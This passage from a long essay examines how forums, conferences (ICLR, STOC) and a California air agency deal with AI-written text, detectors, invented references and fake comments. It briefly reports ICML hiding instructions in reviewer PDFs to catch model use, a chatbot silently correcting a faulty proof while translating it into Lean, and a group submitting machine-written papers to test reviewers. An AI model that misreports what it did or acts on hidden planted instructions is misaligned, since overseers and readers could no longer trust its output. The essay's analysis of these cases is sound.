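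One LessWrong user's experience lends the moderators some support. The user had written two thirds of a long series by dictating it, having Claude (Anthropic's chatbot) clean up the transcript, and editing the result. They objected to the policy because they saw no difference in quality. When they later reread the drafts, they found them "basically useless" for other readers and replaced nearly every sentence. They mainly blamed the dictation, which they said was too sparse. This single case shows an author overrating a machine-assisted draft, but not a machine changing what the author meant.

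The testimony argument works best when readers have to take the writer's word, as with "I was surprised by this result" or "I am fairly sure". It is much weaker when they can check the claim themselves. If a computer verifies a mathematical proof, nobody needs to trust whoever submitted it. The argument also can't explain Wikipedia's ban, the strictest of the three sets of rules, because readers are supposed to rely on an article's sources, not its author's word. Wikipedia's stated reason is that machine text often breaks its content rules.

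One LessWrong moderator offered a different reason, which comes closer to covering all three sites. The moderator cared most about the implied promise that each statement is interesting enough to belong in the conversation. Readers usually assume that an essay's author thought it worth several hours of work. If the author spent only two minutes on it, readers lose that signal, even if every sentence is true.

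### Objections from users

Several users argued that forums should judge posts on their merits and let votes deal with the bad ones. An EA Forum reader, Vasco Grilo, said that people can skim an empty post and downvote it without losing much time. Tremlett and Francis, however, had described posts that look worth reading but turn out on closer analysis to contain a couple of bullet points' worth of ideas, surrounded by repetition. A reader may finish such a post before noticing how little it contains.

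Moderators have more work to do, because they have to decide about every submission from a newcomer. When a user defended AI-assisted writing on LessWrong, a moderator replied that the site was receiving about a dozen obviously machine-written posts a day. The moderator said that skimming and rejecting them took 5 to 15 minutes in total, while finding out which contained a good idea would take hours. The moderator linked to twelve such posts from the previous twelve hours and invited the user to look for the good ideas in them.

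This is a strong practical argument for some kind of filter, but it doesn't show that the filter should target machine authorship. A badly argued human post still passes the detector. One user proposed tuning the detector over time to find bad writing, whoever produced it. That would be fairer if it worked, but nobody in the discussion had a tool that could do it.

Other users thought the rules would do harm. Nanda said that an accurate label would have hurt several of his popular posts, because readers take it as a sign of slop, and that he would probably have broken the rule or published elsewhere. Another user worried that someone doing automated research on AI safety might spend weeks guiding a model to a useful result, only for readers to treat it like a careless post. Habryka answered that current models could not produce such research to his standard, and that the site would have to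 rethink its rules once they could.

Another complaint was that honest authors would give up a useful tool while dishonest ones kept using it. This is a fair criticism of any rule that relies on honesty, and the EA Forum's experience with disclosure supports it. It is also the best reason to use a detector, if the detector is accurate.

The same critic thought the policy ignored people who use language models to write in English as a second language. The EA Forum's moderators recommend asking a model to correct grammar and also accept a full redraft, while LessWrong requires a redraft to go in a block. Some EA Forum readers said they preferred grammatical errors to a machine's approximation of what the author meant, but native speakers can endorse that tradeoff more easily.

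### How accurate AI-text detectors are

Early detectors were poor. Weber-Wulff and colleagues tested 14 of them in 2023, and none reached 80% accuracy. The tools labelled machine text as human more often than the reverse, and did worse on paraphrased text. In the same year, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays by non-native speakers taking an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged more than half of the essays as machine-generated. They relied partly on how predictable the wording was, so they were more likely to flag people who wrote with a smaller vocabulary.

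Current detectors are much better. In 2025, Jabarian and Imas at the University of Chicago found that Pangram had almost no false positives (human texts flagged as machine-written) or false negatives (machine texts it missed) on medium-length and long passages, according to the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR). That result doesn't extend to short comments, which the EA Forum leaves unlabelled. Pangram claims a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, compared with 1% to 5% for its competitors, according to TBPN Digest's *Pangram Labs' AI slop detector goes viral* (2026). The company has a commercial interest in these figures.

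The EA Forum's moderators called Pangram "remarkably accurate" after using it internally for two months. This is weaker evidence than a controlled test, because they did not know whether a person or a machine had written each post. If Pangram labelled a machine-written post as human and the moderators also thought it looked human, they would not have noticed the error.

A critic of LessWrong's policy cited another 2025 study, in which the detector GPTZero gave human-written essays of 350 to 800 words an average 14.75% probability of being machine-written. This average is not an error rate, because a detector that scored every human essay at 15% would never flag one if its threshold were 50%.

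Edited text is harder to classify, partly because people disagree about how it should be classified. Nanda had described substantial machine help with four of his posts, but all four scored zero on LessWrong's detector, and the moderators were content to leave them unlabelled. The detector was wrong on a strict reading of the policy, but right if the test is whether the wording still sounded like Nanda. Conversely, when someone writes an essay in Portuguese and has a model translate it, a detector may correctly flag the English wording even though the ideas and research are the writer's own.

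### Who must show that a machine wrote a text

Even an accurate detector can wrongly flag many people if most of those it checks are innocent. Suppose a forum receives 1,000 posts from newcomers, half of them machine-written, and 1,000 from established users, 2% of them machine-written. Suppose also that a detector flags 90% of the machine-written posts and 1% of the human-written ones.

Among the newcomers, the detector flags 450 machine posts and 5 human ones, so about one accusation in 91 is false. Among the established users, it flags 18 machine posts and about 10 human ones, so more than a third of the accusations are false, even though the detector is equally accurate in both groups. The table shows the same calculation for the error rates that Pangram claims for itself and its rivals.

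| Human posts wrongly flagged | False accusations among newcomers | False accusations among established users |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 0.01% | about 0.5% |
| 1% | about 1% | about 35% |
| 5% | about 5% | about 73% |

The figures are invented, but LessWrong made a similar change when it extended automatic rejection from newcomers to established users. Lowering the threshold at the same time would catch more machine text but, other things being equal, would also flag more human text. The extra false flags hardly matter if the detector is as good as Pangram claims to be, but with an ordinary detector, a flag on an established user's post should prompt an inquiry rather than decide the outcome. The errors are also unlikely to be spread evenly, since someone who naturally writes like a chatbot may be flagged repeatedly.

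By default the accuser has to prove machine authorship, but on LessWrong and the EA Forum a high detector score is enough to reject or label a post, and the author then has to persuade a moderator to reverse the decision. An author loses some readers if a post is wrongly labelled, while a wrongly rejected post stays off the site until someone intervenes. Detector mistakes can do more harm elsewhere, for instance when people use detectors to judge conference reviews or court complaints. As with the ladder Aijaz and colleagues borrowed, the evidence should be stronger where a mistake would do more harm.

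Wikipedia's criteria mostly avoid the problem of proving who wrote a text, but the ban itself doesn't. In the online discussion *Forums that forbid AI content… How's it going?*, a Wikipedia editor with sixteen years' experience says they were falsely accused of adding machine text to an article they had mostly written. The editor complained to Wikipedia's arbitration committee, which dismissed the case, and to the Wikimedia Foundation, which rejected it without giving a reason. This is only the editor's side of the story, but the difficulty is plausible because a finished paragraph seldom contains proof that a person wrote it.

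An author's best evidence is usually the history of the draft. LessWrong's editing software already saves versions of a post, and one user suggested that moderators look at the number of edits and the time spent on them. Honest authors who write on the site could then defend themselves easily. Those who draft in another program and paste in the result would have no such history, and someone determined to cheat could create a false one by typing out a chatbot's essay by hand.

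## Peer review at ICLR 2026 and STOC 2027

LessWrong's moderators can reject a newcomer's post after a quick skim, but research conferences have to give submissions more attention. Computer scientists publish much of their best work at conferences, where organisers ask several experts to assess each paper and explain their assessments. The organisers must respond to every submission that meets the entry rules, and they delegate most of the work to volunteers.

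### How a conference reaches a decision

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the largest in AI research, follows the usual pattern. Authors submit a paper and bear the burden of persuasion. Several reviewers, many of whom have also submitted papers, each write a report with a score, objections and questions. The authors reply, and the reviewers can change their scores. An area chair, a researcher who oversees a batch of papers, then weighs the exchange and decides, supervised by the program chairs who run the conference. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, has set aside eleven days in its 2027 round mainly for reviewers and authors to talk, before the reviewers and area chairs confer in private.

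Reviewers don't have to prove that a paper is bad, but their objections create work. A reviewer can ask in one sentence for a comparison with two more methods. The authors may need a week of experiments to supply it, or an hour to show that it is already in the appendix. If they ignore the request, the area chair may assume it was fair. The need to respond is the tactical burden from Wigmore's property example, and it returns to the authors with every objection, sound or not. The area chair can dismiss a baseless objection, but only after reading enough of the paper to recognise that it is baseless.

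Using language models, authors can produce papers, and reviewers can produce objections, faster than the other side can read or answer them.

### Machine-written reviews at ICLR 2026

For the 2026 conference, 18,054 reviewers wrote 76,139 reviews, according to a retrospective by ICLR's organisers. The organisers accepted 5,355 of the 19,525 valid submissions (27.4%), and authors withdrew another 5,042.

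When the ICLR 2026 reviews came out in November 2025, the AI researcher Graham Neubig complained of reviews that were "very verbose with lots of bullet points" and that asked for unusual analyses. According to *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025), a news report in *Nature*, he suspected that a language model had written them but needed help to prove it, so he offered a reward to anyone who could scan all the papers and reviews. Pangram, whose detector the EA Forum uses, screened 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews and estimated that about 21% of the reviews were fully AI-generated.

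*Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) puts the number of fully AI-generated reviews at 15,899 and reports that more than half of all reviews showed some AI involvement. Pangram also ran its software on ICLR reviews from 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and it labelled none of them as fully AI-generated. Pangram designed this test itself, but the result makes it unlikely that false positives account for much of the 21%. If the AI-generated reviews were spread at random, a paper with four reviews had about a 61% chance of receiving at least one.

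The papers contained much less machine text than the reviews. Pangram found that 61% of papers were mostly human-written and 9% were more than half AI-generated, including several hundred written entirely by AI. Reviewers relied on language models at least as heavily as authors did, so the usual picture of careless authors overwhelming conscientious reviewers only partly fits ICLR 2026.

Some authors received objections that made no sense. Emi mentions one who received 40 AI-generated questions from a single reviewer. If each took 15 minutes to answer, the author would need 10 hours to respond to a text that may have taken a few minutes to produce. According to The Decoder's *Frustrated authors withdraw papers after realizing their reviewers are just lazy LLMs*, other authors withdrew a paper after four reviewers recommended rejection, complaining that reviewers had asked for experiments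 and explanations already in the main text and appendix. The blog post *ICLR, LLM-Generated Reviews, and What the Data Shows* describes a reviewer who objected to "too much empty space", probably because a language model had failed to read the figures. Another reviewer pasted in a chatbot's answer with its introductory remarks.

People publicised these cases because they were annoyed, so the cases don't show what a typical machine-written review was like. On average, the reviews that Pangram classed as AI-generated gave higher scores than the human ones. Emi takes this as evidence that reviewers let the model judge the papers as well as write the reviews, since a model that only polished the prose should not change the score. That is plausible, but another explanation is that reviewers who like a paper may have little to say about it and ask a chatbot to fill the page. Earlier analyses by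 others found that AI-generated reviews scored papers more harshly than human ones. If Pangram is right, machine-written reviews lowered the burden of persuasion for some papers that should have been rejected, and gave other authors pointless work.

### How ICLR dealt with the reviews

Before the complaints began, ICLR already required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and held them responsible for whatever it produced. In a November 2025 statement, ICLR confirmed that reviewers who posted false claims or invented references could have their own papers rejected. It told authors who had received such reviews to send the area chairs a confidential message with the evidence.

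The authors had to prove that a review was bad. This is partly reasonable, because they know their paper best and can quickly point to the page that answers an objection. But it gives them another task when they are already writing replies, and they may hesitate to accuse someone who is scoring their work.

The organisers also did their own search for bad reviews. They ran two detectors on every review and emailed the area chair when both classed a review as entirely machine-written. Requiring both to agree makes a false accusation less likely but misses more machine text. Area chairs treated the flag as one sign of poor quality among others, such as a very short review, because the organisers did not want to punish a reviewer whose judgement was sound and who had used a model to help with the writing.

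This left area chairs with the hard task of judging the reviews. Emi cites the economist Alex Imas's point that working out whether an AI review is any good takes as much effort as reviewing the paper. Imas is right about plausible reviews that praise a paper or criticise its reasoning, but some bad reviews are easier to expose. For example, a complaint that an experiment is missing can be refuted by finding the experiment in the paper.

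Authors also lost some of the benefit of replying, for a reason unrelated to AI. During the discussion period, someone exploited a security flaw in the reviewing website and released the names of many authors, reviewers and area chairs. Threats and attempts at collusion followed. The organisers reset every score to its value before the authors replied, froze the discussion and assigned new area chairs, who had to infer how the discussion would have ended. An author who had persuaded a reviewer to raise a score now needed a new area chair to read the exchange and reach the same view.

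In the retrospective, the penalty ICLR describes for repeatedly writing poor reviews is removal from the reviewer pool. This protects future authors, but someone who had a chatbot write their reviews may not mind being removed.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) obtained stronger evidence in 2026 by hiding instructions in the PDFs it sent to reviewers, directing any language model that read the file to include a particular phrase in the review. ICML caught 506 reviewers using AI despite being under a ban, and rejected about 500 papers as a result. This method shows that a model read the paper, but not that the review was wrong. Reviewers who know about the hidden instruction can also remove it.

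### Why invented references were easier to prove

Some of ICLR's authors had been careless with language models too. Reviewers of BrainMIND, a paper on mapping brain activity, found that its reference list included made-up titles and co-authors named "Jane Doe". The authors corrected the list but withdrew the paper after more errors turned up, The Decoder reports.

ICLR checked the references in all submissions. Its software extracted each reference and searched for it in several bibliographic databases and on the web. The software raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English. Area chairs examined the flagged references first, then the program chairs rechecked them all by hand, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper. The organisers desk-rejected (turned down without a full review) every paper confirmed to contain an invented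 reference, and let the authors appeal. These were some of the 779 desk rejections that year.

Even with three readers, checking that a paper's references exist takes less work than proving that its argument is bad. Anyone can search for a title without knowing the subject, and two people who search properly will usually agree. Authors who think the software has made a mistake can end the dispute by sending a copy of the missing work. As with Wikipedia's G15 deletions, nobody has to establish that a machine wrote the paper. To show that an argument is bad, a reviewer has to read the paper, know the field and explain the flaw. The authors can answer with another argument, and a second expert may agree with them.

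The drawback is that a reference list is a poor guide to the rest of a paper, since a sound experiment may come with an invented citation and a worthless paper may cite everything correctly. ICLR argues that an invented reference breaks its code of ethics, so it doesn't need to show that the results are wrong. The rule also gives authors a reason to check their references before submitting, which takes them less time than it takes three other people afterwards.

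The table sets out who had to prove each point at ICLR 2026 and who did the checking.

| Disputed point | Who had to prove it | Who did the checking |
|---|---|---|
| The paper deserves acceptance | Authors | Reviewers and area chair |
| An objection is baseless | Authors, in their reply | Area chair |
| A flagged review is poor | Organisers | Area chair |
| A reference is invented | Organisers | Area chairs, then program chairs |
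| A paper was rejected by mistake | Authors, on appeal | Organisers |

ICLR's rules for 2027 are meant to reduce the number of papers that need checking. An author may appear on at most 20 submissions, and on only one that has no author qualified to review for the conference. In 2026, about 20% of submissions had no qualified author, according to ICLR. The organisers desk-rejected a quarter of these and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the program committee.

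The rule singles out these papers partly because each paper needs about four reviews and each reviewer writes about four. When no author can review, other people have to supply all of the paper's reviews. The organisers acknowledge that many of these papers were excellent, and that the rule may tempt newcomers to add a senior researcher who contributed nothing. Submissions have kept growing despite the rule, and ICLR 2027 received about 60,000, three times as many as the year before.

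### STOC's new rules

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC) is a leading conference in theoretical computer science, where most papers consist of mathematical proofs. It received about 800 submissions in both 2025 and 2026. Submissions to two similar conferences, SODA and ITCS, then grew by 50% and 66% in a year. STOC's program committee of 99 researchers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions for 2027, and perhaps many more if it did nothing.

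The committee explained that people can now use AI to make progress on important open problems without understanding the problem, the area or why anyone cares about it. It feared that there would be too many papers to discuss properly, that more of them would be mediocre, and that some speakers wouldn't be able to answer basic questions about their own results.

*On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) gives some evidence from reviewing for SODA. At least 12 of the 42 papers in William Kretschmer's pile were low-quality and relied heavily on AI. That is 29%, close to the one third of all submissions that would be additional after a 50% increase, although it is only one reviewer's pile. Half of the 12 were obviously worthless, and Kretschmer dealt with them alone. The others took up experts' time. One received good scores from experts who had read its polished opening pages and had not noticed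 that the later proofs had no substance. Another came from people who admitted that they had never read it. They were testing whether machine-written papers could get past reviewers, and planned to use the reviews to train their paper-writing model.

STOC adopted these rules for 2027:

- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Every author must be human, and the reviewers can see the authors' names.
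- The organisers post all submissions publicly.
- At least one author must record a video of 20 to 30 minutes explaining the paper.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models, but must disclose how.

STOC did not ban AI-generated work, and a ban would have excluded some good papers. In *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences*, Feige (2026) observed in August that AI tools, with hardly any human help, were increasingly producing work comparable to papers at major theory conferences.

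A researcher whose name appears on a public list next to a worthless paper may lose some reputation, whereas the earlier model of drafting and checking assumed that writers lose nothing by failing. The committee also wanted complete papers instead of drafts rushed to meet the deadline. Reviewers can also put a public paper into a language model without breaching confidentiality, which should make checking faster.

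STOC's instructions require the author to appear in the video and do the presenting, though AI may help with the slides. The video can't correct an error or supply a proof missing from the paper. If the video does not arrive by the deadline, the organisers treat the paper as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, so the rule adds much more work for authors than for reviewers. In the earlier model, a video that took three hours to prepare would raise the chance of success a writer needs from 1% to 16%. Someone who had never read the paper would need much longer to prepare the video.

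The video works like a burden of production, because a paper without one gets no further. Reviewers may also reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering the paper's technical merits. This seems to conflict with the committee's statement that the paper, not the video, is the main thing under evaluation. A paper with a correct theorem could be rejected because its author is a nervous speaker.

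STOC's call for papers shifts more of the reviewers' work onto authors. Reviewers should not have to reconstruct the main ideas from an opaque presentation or search for them in a long paper, and the committee may desk-reject a badly explained paper. Authors must include proofs that let a reader fully verify the main claims, but reviewers may choose whether to read beyond the first twelve pages. The SODA paper with empty proofs would satisfy a reviewer who stopped after twelve pages, though a video might expose the paper's authors if the reviewer watched it.

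### Objections and early results

In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow welcomed the video partly because it adds friction. He thought faking a video of an author would cost too much for now. But he worried that judging papers by their videos would disadvantage people who aren't native English speakers and strengthen unconscious biases. STOC has promised to ignore production quality, but an accent can still bias a listener however good the recording is.

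The loss of anonymity raises the same concern. STOC had hidden authors' names since 2023. ICLR still hides them during review, then reveals them on all papers, including rejected ones, so authors risk their reputation while staying anonymous to reviewers. STOC could have done the same if it had not required an author to be visible in the video.

Fortnow also pointed out that the limit of five could hurt students whose supervisor is an author on many papers. The committee's September call had required authors to post their papers on arXiv, the repository where many scientists share work before review. Hahnel (2026) reports in *What's so wrong with everyone and anyone publishing "research"?* that arXiv limited each person to two new submissions a month from 1 October. This would have made the requirement awkward for anyone with several papers to submit that month. STOC later explained that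 the organisers post the papers themselves.

Gasarch (2026) raises a different problem with the disclosure rule in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?*, asking what reviewers are supposed to do with the information. If AI use doesn't count against a paper, authors have no reason to lie about it, but reviewers have no obvious reason to ask, since they should be looking for errors anyway. Kretschmer, who wants detailed disclosures to be mandatory, found that SODA's vague requirement achieved little. Authors who broke it were rarely punished, and only a few of the honest ones wrote enough to be useful.

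Disclosures could become less honest if they affect how people are judged. In *How Will We Judge?*, a post about hiring, Fortnow (2026) predicts that once departments use disclosures to assess candidates, people will word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. The curl project had already seen reporters stop admitting AI use when an admission brought extra questions. A disclosure might still help a reviewer decide where to look first, for example if the authors say that a model wrote one proof and they checked the others line by line.

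Asking authors to explain their work avoids relying on their account of how they produced it. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that the machine learning journal TMLR asked authors simple questions about their own papers, such as what a symbol meant or which part of the text supported a claim in the abstract. Some could not answer. Fortnow writes that a group of theory faculty has recommended a similar approach to hiring. Departments would consider at most three of a candidate's papers from July 2026 onwards and test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them, perhaps in a blackboard talk.

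These tests show whether someone who has provided the reasons behind a paper also possesses them, in Aijaz and colleagues' terms. They don't show whether the paper is correct, because an author can understand a mistaken proof without spotting the mistake.

The only early result from STOC is the number of submissions. STOC's public list contained 1,665 papers in early November, more than twice the previous total and slightly above the top of the committee's forecast. The number may fall, since authors had two more weeks to send a video and those who didn't would drop out. If three committee members handled each paper, each member would have about 50 papers, compared with 24 when there were 800 submissions.

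This doesn't prove that the rules failed, because nobody knows how many papers would have arrived without them. A cap on papers per person can't do much if the growth comes from more people submitting. The committee will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027, and the talks in June will show whether the authors can answer questions about their results.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Unlike most other authors, mathematicians can meet the burden of persuasion by writing a proof in a formal language such as Lean and having a computer check that each step follows from the ones before. If the check succeeds, a reader doesn't have to follow the argument.

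On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics papers that an unreleased model had written. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing power as ChatGPT Pro uses in three hours of thinking. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that around 45% of the papers came with some Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three papers because of a sign error, and none of the three had Lean code.

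A Lean proof can settle more than the reproducers the curl team asks for, because it covers every case of a theorem, but a reader still has to find out which theorem it proves.

Xena illustrates this with Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. A short piece of Lean code appears to state the theorem for all natural numbers. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, though it would reject any attempted proof. A more dangerous mistake would make the statement true but easier to prove than the theorem in the paper.

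Someone who reads Lean can usually catch such mistakes quickly, and this is where formal proof saves the most work. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, but the statement takes only two. The reader has to understand those two lines and can leave the rest to the computer. The saving shrinks when the statement relies on complicated definitions. Another company, Axiom, produced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked that they were all correct.

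Xena counted 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code and found that in around 38 cases (13%), the code did not state the paper's main result. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and it has promised to add more code. Still, a reader who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that the code covers the main result.

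Somebody also has to run the check. When Anthropic asked Xena's author to look at its 13 million lines of Lean code, his computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, so the company that made the claim covered much of the cost of checking it. The reader must also make sure that the code doesn't add unproved assumptions or use Lean's "sorry" keyword, which lets an author skip a step. Lean had a bug in 2026 that affected its reliability, though this is a smaller worry than a statement badly translated into Lean.

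Even when the formal statement is right, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which gives −1 at x = 0, whereas the original expression gives 1. When asked to turn this argument into Lean, the chatbot silently used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean accepted the resulting proof, which was a sound proof of a true theorem, although the original argument was still invalid.

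Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. One estimate in the paper requires control of four extra derivatives, while the closest Lean theorem requires five. The Lean code still establishes the main result, that solutions to the equations can break down in finite time, but it doesn't confirm the paper's stronger estimate, which another mathematician might want to reuse. A reader can therefore rely on the code for the main theorem once someone has checked the statement, but still has to read the written argument to build on it.

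In *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor therefore advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean statements even if an AI writes the code. This would move some of the checking back to authors, who know best what they meant to prove.

Authors can also ask a language model to look for errors in an ordinary written proof. *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) describes how the mathematician Tim Gehrunger used AI to search for counterexamples to claims in arXiv papers. He found major errors in 5.95% of 656 papers posted before August 2026, and in 1.46% of 137 papers from August and September. Many colleagues had told him that they now check drafts with AI before posting, which would explain the fall. But 1.46% of 137 is only two papers. If authors use models similar to Gehrunger's, they will also remove exactly the errors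 his search can find, and others may remain.

None of this helps a conference decide which papers are worth presenting. ICLR's organisers distinguish a paper's correctness, which is mostly an objective matter, from its significance, which depends on a research community's taste. *Ignore the Writing* (Kostakos, 2026) proposes splitting review along the same line. Authors would submit a 1,500-word summary and a machine-verifiable appendix of any length. Models would check the appendix, and human reviewers would judge only whether the work was worth doing. This suits proofs better than most experiments, because a computer can confirm that an analysis follows from the data even if someone made up the data.

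Understanding a proof also takes more than checking it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking every step of an early handwritten proof of an important lemma. When he began to present it, his supervisor stopped him and asked for the intuition, and Fortnow had none. He adds that human proofs were often badly written too, and that a reader who gets stuck can now ask an AI for help.

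Gasarch (2026) writes in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* that OpenAI's papers were hard to read even for experts. After releasing them, the company pledged $5 million to an initiative at the Simons Foundation, which is meant to help mathematicians make sense of AI-generated results and use them in further work. That is about $6,900 for each of the 722 papers, though the initiative isn't limited to them.

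## Public comments on a Southern California air-quality rule

The weight of a comment to a public agency can depend partly on who sent it and how many other people agree, while a correct proof is equally good whoever submits it. In June 2025, the air-quality agency for the Los Angeles region rejected a plan to phase down gas heaters after receiving more than 20,000 emails opposing it. Staff contacted some of the people named as senders, and three said they knew nothing about the emails.

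### What agencies must do with comments

When an American agency proposes a rule, it usually opens a comment docket, a file to which anyone can send facts, objections and opinions. Officials are supposed to learn from the comments what they have missed. An agency may adopt a rule that most commenters oppose, because comments are not votes. An installer's evidence that a required heater won't fit in most apartments should count for more than a thousand comments saying only that the writer dislikes the plan.

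The Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to consider the relevant material they receive and explain the rule they adopt. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) that they must also answer significant comments, which roughly means those raising a point that could change the rule. An agency can answer ten thousand copies of the same objection with one response. But a court may strike down the rule if the agency overlooks a single significant objection, so all the comments have to be searched.

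This federal duty doesn't bind the South Coast Air Quality Management District (South Coast AQMD), a regional agency set up under California law. The rulemaking procedures in California's own Administrative Procedure Act apply to state agencies, not regional ones. *SB 1159* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of a bill discussed below, lists two more relevant laws. The Brown Act lets members of the public address a local board at its regular meetings. The California Environmental Quality Act requires an agency to consider comments on a draft environmental review if they arrive in time.

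Because the air district had prepared an environmental assessment of its heater rules, it had to answer significant environmental objections in writing. It did not have to answer each person who wrote that a new heater would cost too much, so the emails created less required work than they would have in a federal docket. They could still affect the decision, because many board members are local politicians who care what voters think.

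The rules' supporters had the burden of persuasion. A California air district must make formal findings before adopting a rule, including that the rule is necessary, but it needs no such findings to leave things as they are. Opponents only had to stop a majority from supporting the rules, not prove that the rules were bad.

### Fake comments before chatbots

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed repealing its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing down particular websites, and received about 22 million comments. The New York Attorney General's office reported in 2021 that nearly 18 million of them were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had produced around 8.5 million comments supporting repeal, many in the names of real people who had not agreed to take part. One college student who opposed repeal had used an automated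 program to submit more than 7 million comments under invented names.

The FCC repealed the rules and said it had not relied on comments without substance. If that is true, the fake comments did not change its reasoning, but they made the docket useless as a record of public opinion.

Before ChatGPT existed, anyone with a list of names and a few stock paragraphs could already forge comments by the million, so language models did not create this problem.

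In June 2021 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises federal agencies on procedure, published recommendations on managing such comments. It treated large letter-writing campaigns, computer-generated text and false attribution as separate problems that can overlap. It advised agencies to let people whose names were misused report it and ask for the comment to be removed or anonymised, even after the comment deadline. If the agency only removes the name, it can still consider the argument.

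### The campaign against the heater rules

The proposal to amend Rules 1111 and 1121 took nearly two years to prepare. The rules limit emissions of nitrogen oxides, a main ingredient of smog, from gas furnaces and small water heaters. In October 2024 the regional gas utility, SoCalGas, objected in its *Comments on Proposed Amendments to Rule 1111 and Rule 1121* (2024) that residents would have to replace about 10 million appliances with electric ones as the old ones wore out.

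The milder version that reached the board would still have let people buy gas heaters. According to Takemura, in *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*, manufacturers would have had to aim for electric heat pumps to be 30% of their heater sales by 2027 and 90% by 2036, and pay $50 to $500 for each gas appliance they sold. The agency expected the rules to prevent about 2,500 premature deaths.

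Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, hired a Washington company called CiviClick to organise opposition. CiviClick advertises itself as an AI-powered platform for grassroots campaigns. Its chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said it had contacted more than half a million people in the region and generated over 20,000 messages. Agency insiders told the *Los Angeles Times* that most agenda items attract only a handful of comments.

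The board set its hearing for 6 June 2025, according to its May agenda (South Coast AQMD, 2025). About 250 people attended online or in person, and the board rejected the proposal 7 to 5. It sent the rules back to a committee, with no date for another vote.

That August, Klink said in a sponsored article in the trade magazine *Campaigns & Elections* that CiviClick had "made the ultimate difference". Public records requests later revealed more about how the emails had been sent and how staff had responded. The *Los Angeles Times* published the story in February 2026, and Government Technology also ran it under the title *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*. According to Takemura, the agency's cybersecurity team had contacted 172 of the named senders to ask whether they had written or authorised their emails. Only five replied, of whom two confirmed their message and three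 said they knew nothing about it.

Klink said that the agency did a poor job of telling millions of people what the rules would cost, and that CiviClick informed them and made it easy to complain. He added that almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. He did not say who had paid for the campaign. He is a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of SoCalGas.

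Some of the opposition was clearly real. One opposing comment, which the agency posted in May 2025, came from a retiree on a fixed income who said he could not afford to adapt his home and invited staff to phone him. The City of Santa Ana's *Opposition to South Coast AQMD Proposed Amendments to Rules 1111 and 1121* (2025), a staff report dated eleven days after the vote, called public engagement on the rules insufficient.

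### How much the evidence establishes

The number of emails and the use of CiviClick are not in serious doubt, since agency staff and the company agree on both. The 20,000 figure counts messages, and one person may have sent several. Even if each came from a different resident, the senders would be about 0.1% of the district's 17 million people. CiviClick also chose whom to contact. A random survey of a thousand residents would have been better evidence of what the region wanted.

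The agency's check proves very little about consent. Three out of five is 60%, but with so few answers the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 95%. A bigger problem is that 167 people did not answer. People whose names had been misused might have been more likely to reply, or less likely if they mistook the agency's message for another scam. The table shows how much the estimate depends on those who did not answer, assuming that the 172 people contacted were typical of all 20,000 senders.

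| If the 167 who did not answer... | Share of emails sent without consent | Number out of 20,000 |
|---|---|---|
| had all agreed to send an email | 1.7% | about 350 |
| were like the five who answered | 60% | 12,000 |
| had all known nothing about it | 99% | about 19,800 |

Even by the lowest estimate, hundreds of people's names were misused, unless some of the three had clicked through a form and forgotten it. The agency said it could not reach a conclusion about the whole batch.

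Staff also noticed that one email thanked Wayne Nastri, the agency's executive officer, for opposing a rule that his own staff had written, and that several messages in different people's names came from the same CiviClick address. The shared address is weak evidence of forgery, because a campaign platform may send mail for people who have agreed to it. The email to Nastri suggests that nobody read it carefully before it went out, which could equally happen with or without a real sender.

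Nobody has shown that a language model wrote any of the emails. The *Los Angeles Times* said it was unclear how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger has since denied that the campaign used any, although CiviClick sells AI tools for personalising messages. He has an obvious interest in denying it, but his accusers bear the burden of persuasion.

By June 2026 the claim had nevertheless entered the legislative record. A coalition of local government associations wrote to the Assembly committee that a consultant had used AI tools to generate 20,000 emails and that "many" of the people contacted had been unaware of them, although the actual number was three.

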